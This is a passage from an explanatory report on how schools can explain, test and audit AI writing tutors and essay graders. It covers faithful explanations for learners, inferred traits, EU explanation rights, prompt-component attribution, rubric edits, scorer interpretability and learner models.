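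The first group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the second group. They made about 70% of the possible improvement on the test, compared with about 20%. This is a surprisingly large difference for 27 extra seconds per hint, and it needs replication with more students. Both groups had access to explanations, so the study compares two ways of presenting them and can't show that giving explanations is better than giving none. Students who saw the explanations automatically tended to find them more distracting and confusing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

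Recent studies with language models have mostly measured outcomes other than learning. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), participants rated a language model's explanations of students' skill levels well above a human teacher's, but their ratings of how well they understood the system's purpose hardly differed between the two. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examined styles of AI explanation with human tutors who were judging praise for students.

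None of these studies tests whether learners do better when they are told which part of a prompt affected their feedback. To find out, a school could give some learners only the feedback, others the feedback with a plausible explanation, and others the feedback with a tested explanation, then compare their revised essays.

### A bad explanation and a faithful one

The tutor might answer the learner's question like this:

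> I started with spelling because correct spelling helps readers follow your argument. My feedback is based only on your essay.

The first sentence is a plausible reason that nobody has tested, and the experiment with line D contradicts the second. The explanation also gives her nothing to correct and leaves out the missing evidence. For the first of the two invented tutors, which comments on spelling only when there are mistakes, a faithful explanation could be:

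> Your essay has four misspelled words. When we corrected them, the tutor almost never started with spelling. Your profile says you are learning English, and the tutor starts with spelling more often when a profile says this. We can't tell whether this affected the comment you got. If your profile is wrong, you can ask your teacher to correct it and get you new feedback. We suggest working on your argument first, because it needs evidence.

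Each clause depends on a different finding:

| Clause | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Four misspelled words | A direct check of the essay |
| Almost never started with spelling after correction | 2 percent of responses to the corrected essay opened with spelling |
| The profile says she is learning English | Line D in the saved prompt |
| More often when it sees that | 65 percent of responses with the line and 35 percent without it, from 40 responses each |
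| We can't tell whether this changed the comment | The counts show a tendency, not the cause of one response |
| The teacher can correct the profile | A school procedure, and a check that the next prompt contains the correction |
| Work on the argument first | The rubric and a teacher's reading of the essay |

The explanation uses "more often" rather than a number because the interval for the difference is very wide. The last clause, which doesn't come from attribution, is there because an accurate account of why the tutor began with spelling could otherwise suggest that spelling was the right place to begin.

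The second tutor's comment would need a different explanation. The learner should hear that the tutor often gives this advice to students with her designation even when their spelling is correct. The school should also withdraw the comment and change the tutor, because explaining bad feedback doesn't correct it.

A learner who receives a grade also needs to know what would have changed it. If the grader took off two points for missing evidence, a tester can add a relevant fact to a copy of the essay and have the system grade both versions several times. If the score rises, the school can tell the learner that evidence would have helped. The tester should also try adding an irrelevant fact of the same length. If that raises the score just as much, the grader is rewarding length, and the school should fix the grader before advising anyone to write more.

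### Whether to show an inferred trait

Line D is a record about the learner, and she needs to see it to correct it. Deciding what to show her is harder when the tutor has inferred a trait that nobody recorded, such as a disability or her ethnicity.

The main argument for showing a student the inference is that she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about. If the guess lowers the quality of her feedback, hiding it protects the school more than the student. Users of Chen and colleagues' dashboard appreciated seeing a chatbot's guesses about them, but a child who reads that software has flagged her for a possible disability may react very differently. Conati and colleagues' explanations included a page titled "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?", but their questionnaires did not ask how students felt about that label.

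The guess may also be wrong. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash infer learning preferences from conversations, and it recommends treating inferred profiles as uncertain signals. When a trait is rare, even an accurate method can misidentify half of the students it flags, as in the earlier example of a probe for English learners.

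Displaying a guess about the learner creates further risks because the software has to extract and store it, which turns a temporary computation into a sensitive record. Parents, teachers or classmates may then see, for example, a guess about a disability that the learner has chosen not to tell them about.

A second option lets her correct the tutor's behavior without showing her its guess. The tutor could ask whether she wants it to explain difficult words, use shorter paragraphs or comment on her argument first. She can answer without revealing a diagnosis or seeing an unverified one. But her answers may not cancel the inference, just as a stated identity didn't always cancel a stereotyped guess in *Reading Between the Prompts*. The school would have to test whether the tutor follows her choices.

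The third option is not to use the trait. This is the best choice for ethnicity, because the tutor has no good teaching reason to change writing feedback because of a guess about it. But deleting a field from the profile won't stop the model from inferring ethnicity from names or topics, and an instruction to ignore ethnicity may fail. The school has to change the names and topics in many essays and check that the quality of the feedback stays the same. For a disability, ignoring everything connected with it could remove useful help, so the tutor should respond to needs the learner has stated and to difficulties visible in her work.

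A reasonable policy would combine these options. The school would tell learners that the tutor can infer personal traits, report any effects it has measured, and describe what is visible in the essay, such as missing articles, without naming a trait. If the school already holds an inferred trait about a learner, she could ask to see it with a trusted adult and have it corrected or deleted. She would decide whether to see the guess, although younger students may not know to ask.

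### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats important uses of AI in education as high-risk because such systems may "determine the educational and professional course of a person's life" (quoted in Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025, *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*). Kieser and colleagues describe educational AI as mostly high-risk and ask for finer distinctions, but Annex III of the Act is already fairly specific. It covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even if its purpose is to steer later learning, so Annex III clearly covers automated grading and may cover the writing tutor.

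Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A learner has this right when a school bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed final exam could meet these conditions, but one comment on a draft probably wouldn't.

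A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in education to December 2, 2027. It is less clear when a learner can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86. That article is in a different chapter from those duties, so delaying them doesn't automatically delay the right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a school could argue that it has no effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. Schools would be wise to prepare for requests now.

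The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It added that telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different could be enough.

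Running the tutor with and without line D produces this kind of information. For example, a school could report that changing the designation left the grade unchanged in 38 of 40 runs. The right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it may not apply if a teacher reads the essay and decides the grade. It is more likely to apply if the teacher just confirms the system's grade.

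Attribution provides only part of what these laws require. It can show how personal data or a rubric line affected the system's output, but the school has to document what the teacher did with that output. Attribution also can't show that the grade was fair or that the school was allowed to use the designation. To answer a request months later, the school also needs the saved prompt, the response and the model version, because a test on a newer model might give a different result.

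## Showing authors which instruction, rubric line or material had the effect

A learner asks about one comment, but the author of a course needs to know what the prompt does across many learners. The author wrote the rubric to put argument first and the lesson to teach evidence, and wants to know whether the tutor's feedback follows them. Six steps can answer this:

1. Collect a random sample of responses with their full prompts, including responses that don't have the unwanted feature.
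2. Define the feature, as for a counterfactual experiment.
3. For each response in the sample, remove one prompt part at a time and generate a new response.
4. For each part, count how many responses lost the feature and how many gained it.
5. Change one part.
6. Run the old and new prompts on essays that played no role in the earlier steps.

If token probabilities are available, the author can average the change in the feature's probability instead of counting. Log-probabilities are less suitable for this average because a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 changes them as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

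An author comparing several wordings of the same line needs to adjust the Shapley values, because a prompt can contain only one wording. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) therefore averages each component's contribution only over the prompts that could include it.

### Defining a feature that can be counted

Replies that open with spelling are easy to count, but measuring how far a reply follows an instruction such as "guide the learner without giving the answer" requires a scale. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) developed a five-level scale for this in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* and applied it to 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini gave to 203 students in a university course on AI.

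| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to think or try first | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant concept or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's task | 55.2% |

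More than 95 percent of the replies gave an explanation or a solution. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so this is a baseline for one older model without teaching instructions. An author who adds "give a hint first" can run the same student questions with and without that instruction and measure how much the percentage falls.

The author also has to check the labels, whether a person or a model assigns them. Two human readers agreed on 95 percent of 300 replies, but the GPT-4o-mini classifier that labeled the full set matched their final labels only about 75 percent of the time. Its errors were mostly Solving replies labeled as Explaining, which hardly affects the combined share. But only two of the 300 replies were hints, and the classifier missed both. An author who wants more hints would need to test the classifier on a sample that contains many of them.

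A shift toward hints would show that the instruction worked, but it wouldn't show that students learned more. The average level of help explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variance in students' exam scores, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. Nearly all replies were at the top two levels, so the data could hardly show whether hints work better.

### Two hundred responses

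Suppose the author of the writing tutor collects 200 responses to different learners whose profile line (D) says "English language learner". In 120 of them, the first comment is about spelling. The author keeps the instruction and the essay in every prompt and removes the other parts one at a time. These are invented results:

| Part removed | No longer spelling first | Newly spelling first | Total spelling first | Net change |
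|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged prompt, run again) | 19 | 17 | 118 | −2 |
| Profile line | 78 | 6 | 48 | −72 |
| Rubric line on spelling | 26 | 18 | 112 | −8 |
| Rubric line on argument | 12 | 30 | 138 | +18 |
| Lesson | 32 | 31 | 119 | −1 |

The profile line accounts for 72 of the 120 spelling-first responses. The 95 percent interval for its effect runs from 29 to 43 percentage points. The rubric's spelling line has a small effect that could be due to chance, so rewriting it would probably change little. Removing the rubric's argument line leads to more spelling comments, so that line works in the intended direction.

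Single removals can miss parts that replace each other, so the author also removes the profile line and the rubric's spelling line together. Suppose 41 responses still open with spelling. With v as the number of spelling-first responses, the interaction between the two lines is:

I = v(both) − v(profile line only) − v(spelling line only) + v(neither) = 120 − 112 − 48 + 41 = 1

A value near zero means that the two effects simply add together. A large negative value would mean that either line alone is enough to produce the effect, and a large positive one that both are needed. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) computes such interactions, averaged over combinations of the other components, to choose which prompting techniques to combine.

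*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a method called ProCut that shortens prompts by scoring their parts and removing those of little use. Deleting every part with a small effect is risky for a tutor, because an instruction on what to do when a learner mentions self-harm may have no effect on 200 ordinary essays and still be the most important line in the prompt.

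### Rewording the profile line

The author rewrites the profile line rather than deleting it, because it should lead the tutor to explain difficult words. The new version reads "English language learner: explain difficult words, but choose the topic of the comment by the rubric." The author tests it on 200 new essays by learners with the same designation. Teachers who haven't seen the feedback decide whether each essay needs a spelling comment first.

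| Teachers' choice | Essays | Spelling first, old line | Spelling first, new line | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling first | 40 | 36 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Another topic first | 160 | 82 | 22 | 64 | 4 |

The tutor's choice of topic now matches the teachers' for 168 essays instead of 114. But the new line may have made feedback worse for learners who needed help with spelling first. Matches on their essays fell from 36 to 30 out of 40, a drop barely distinguishable from chance, so the author should test more of these essays. The author should also count how often the tutor explains difficult words, because the line must still serve its original purpose.

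*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts corrections and new errors separately because a net gain can hide the new errors. Here the new line corrected 66 of 86 wrong choices, or 77 percent, and made 12 of 114 right ones wrong, or 11 percent. *RubricWorld* accepts a rubric edit only if fresh answers show with statistical confidence that it corrects at least 80 percent of the targeted errors and reverses at most 8 percent of the correct decisions. By those limits, the author would have to reject the new line. A school can reasonably choose looser limits for feedback on drafts, but it should choose them before seeing the results.

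Their method uses the results of past edits to predict which new edit is worth testing. It raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on one set of student essays from 18 to 47 percent. The original accuracy was close to chance, since there were six possible scores, and the improved grader was still wrong more than half the time.

Pu and colleagues also show that an edit's effect can depend on earlier edits. The same edit corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 when it followed one revision, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when it followed another. An author who later changes the rubric should therefore test the new profile line again.

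### Whether scores follow an edited rubric

An author who edits a grader's rubric expects the scores to change accordingly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the criterion for judging a chatbot's response in each of 1,000 health conversations. The judge, a small Qwen model, should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 17 percent of one chatbot's responses and 32 percent of another's. Some of the failures may come from faulty reversals, since another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and larger judges may do better.

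Scores can also change when a rubric's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric shifted scores, especially for methods that rely directly on the rubric's text. An author should therefore compare each edit's effect on scores with the effect of paraphrasing the old rubric.

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined whether models that score essays have separate internal controls for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. They used 25 open models with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students that includes short answers, emails and essays. Human raters had given each response one overall score.

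Probes first tested whether the hidden states contained information about the human score. At the best layer, the probes explained an average of 77 percent of the variance in scores for essays, 63 percent for emails and 43 percent for short answers. After a correction for choosing the best layer, they beat chance in all 25 models for essays, in 22 for emails and in only 9 for short answers.

The researchers then looked for a direction for each criterion. They had Llama 3.3 70B worsen 26 good responses on one criterion at a time, producing 104 copies. Two trained raters, who knew that each copy was worse on one criterion, identified that criterion every time. To get each direction, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the worsened copies from that of the originals.

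For emails and essays, the criteria had partly separate directions. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions for argument relevance and grammar had a similarity of −0.10, and those for grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49. In short answers, grammar and spelling had the same direction.

Finally, they steered the models with these directions while the models scored the worsened copies. With p(k) as the model's probability for score k among the possible scores, they measured the expected score:

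E = Σ k × p(k)

Five of the six directions raised scores, by 0.17 to 0.36 points. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, and argument relevance had no detectable effect. If the directions were separate controls, the grammar direction should help an essay with worsened grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. On average, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.7 percent of the effect.

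The result held up in several checks. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the matching direction raised scores by 0.67 points and mismatched ones raised them by 0.61. Removing the overlap between each pair of directions left both about equally effective. In the seven models that agreed best with human raters, the matching direction's advantage was only 0.011 points.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control rather than six independent ones. They leave open whether the models merge criteria that the test keeps separate or imitate human raters, who often let their overall impression of an essay affect their score for each criterion (the halo effect).

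Another possible explanation is that the model judged grammar and vocabulary separately and added up the results. A higher vocabulary judgment could then make up for bad grammar, and both directions would raise the total equally. The experiment measured only one overall score per response, so separate scores for each criterion would be a better test.

The experiment also changed hidden states rather than the text of a rubric, and the models were weaker scorers than the instruction-trained models that schools are likely to use. So it doesn't show that editing a rubric is useless. But an author can't assume that a line labeled "argument" controls how much the argument affects the score, even if the grader's scores agree well with teachers' scores.

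To check, the author can weaken only the argument in one copy of each essay and only the spelling in another, then grade all versions with the old and new rubrics. Suppose the new rubric gives argument more weight, with these invented results:

| Copy | Points lost, old rubric | Points lost, new rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Argument weakened | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Spelling worsened | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The grader has become slightly stricter about everything, and spelling still counts twice as much as argument. Requesting each criterion's score separately may help. In an exploratory test, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that this halved the halo effect compared with requesting all the scores at once.

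### An explicit learner model

Authors also write instructions, such as "give more help to beginners", that depend on what the learner knows. The tutor's language model can infer this from the conversation, or a dedicated learner model can estimate the learner's mastery of each skill from a record of answers.

In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues compared the two on data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. After cleaning, the data contained 450,146 answers by 7,981 students. The models predicted whether a student's next answer would be correct, and were tested on students who were not in the training data.

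The dedicated model used deep knowledge tracing (DKT), in which a small neural network updates its estimates after every answer. The language model was Llama 3 8B, both in its original form and fine-tuned on the same data. The AUC in the table is the AUROC used earlier for neurons. Here it measures how well a model separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

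| Measure | DKT | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Early errors, steady students | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Early errors, fluctuating students | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Volatility | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Inconsistency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Training time | 51 seconds | | 198 hours |

The early errors matter because a tutor that misjudges a new student may start with the wrong help. Volatility and inconsistency measure stability over time. With Pₜ as the estimated mastery of a skill after attempt t, volatility is the average size of the change between attempts:

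V = Σ |Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁| / (T − 1)

Inconsistency is the share of changes in the wrong direction, such as a lower estimate after a correct answer. DKT did best on every measure, but about two in five of its updates were still in the wrong direction. Hooshyar and colleagues call its updates stable and directionally correct, which is true only in comparison with Llama.

The comparison also put the language model, Llama, at a disadvantage because it received problem numbers and skill names but not the text of the problems. Hooshyar and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 and another language model matched dedicated models on single predictions when they had detailed text. The results support using a dedicated model for long records of right and wrong answers, but they provide little evidence about essays.

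Some dedicated models also let an author trace each estimate. Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older method than DKT, needs only four numbers per skill: the initial probability of mastery, the probability g of guessing correctly, the probability s of a slip, and the probability of learning the skill at each attempt. After a correct answer, a mastery estimate P becomes:

P′ = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

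If P is 0.40, s is 0.10 and g is 0.20, then P′ is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. With a 0.10 chance of learning at this attempt, the new estimate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.78. If a fixed rule moves learners above 0.70 to the next skill, the author can explain why this learner moved on. DKT's estimates are also easy to save, but the neural network that produces them is much harder to explain.

The choice of teaching action can be just as explicit. In *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026), the tutor selects one of six actions, such as accepting the answer or giving a conceptual hint, before it writes anything. During development, the researchers used simulated students to compare each action with letting the student continue, and found that nearly half of the interventions in existing tutoring data brought no benefit or did harm. A trained model selects the action, so the record shows which action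 it chose but not why.

To build an explicit learner model, someone has to define the skills, link every task to them and collect answers from many learners. Such a model is hard to apply to writing, which rarely produces answers that are simply right or wrong, and to new learners, who have no record. Its estimate of a learner's skills may also have no effect on the feedback the language model writes. In the experiment by Borchers and Shou, as Hooshyar and colleagues describe it, language models' responses changed only when the prompt lacked the student's incorrect steps, not when it lacked other information such as hints.

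A language model can work from the learner's first message and notice a problem that nobody had listed as a skill. For the writing tutor, it makes sense to combine the model with a fixed rule. The model first reads the essay without the profile line and records whether the argument has evidence. A fixed rule based on the rubric then chooses the topic. After that, a second request adds the profile line and asks for the comment, so the line can still affect the wording but not the choice of topic. The author only has to check that the comment stays on that topic.

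### Common errors

An average can hide opposite effects. In the table of 200 responses, removing the lesson reduces spelling-first feedback by only one response overall, but 63 responses changed, compared with 36 when the author ran the same prompt again. Suppose half the responses come from each of two assignments, and removing the lesson reduces spelling-first feedback by 18 responses on one and increases it by 17 on the other. The lesson's closing reminder to check spelling may matter most on the first assignment, and its examples of evidence may matter most on the second. The author should look at the results by assignment and by group of learners, and confirm any surprising difference on new essays.

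Another error is to test an edit on the same responses that led to it. Of the 120 spelling-first responses, 19 changed when the author ran the same prompt again, so an edit that does nothing would seem to fix 16 percent of them. Reusing the held-out essays after every failed edit causes a similar problem, because the author gradually fits the prompt to those essays. Pu and colleagues use a fresh set for each round.

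Authors may also mistake a correlation across learners for a cause. If learners with the designation get more spelling comments than their classmates, the reason may be that they misspell more words. In Lee and colleagues' data, students' next message asked the assistant to write something 29.7 percent of the time after a complete solution and 19.2 percent of the time after an explanation. Students who ask for writing get more solutions and also tend to ask for writing again, which can make it look as if solutions make students dependent. Among replies to writing requests, the rates were 48.0 percent after a solution and 47.2 percent after an explanation, and for three other common types of request the gap was at most 2.5 percentage points.

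Finally, the model may change between the two runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that upgrades within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. The author should run the old and new prompts on the same model version, and regularly grade a fixed set of essays to detect changes. In that study, a set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of five shifts.
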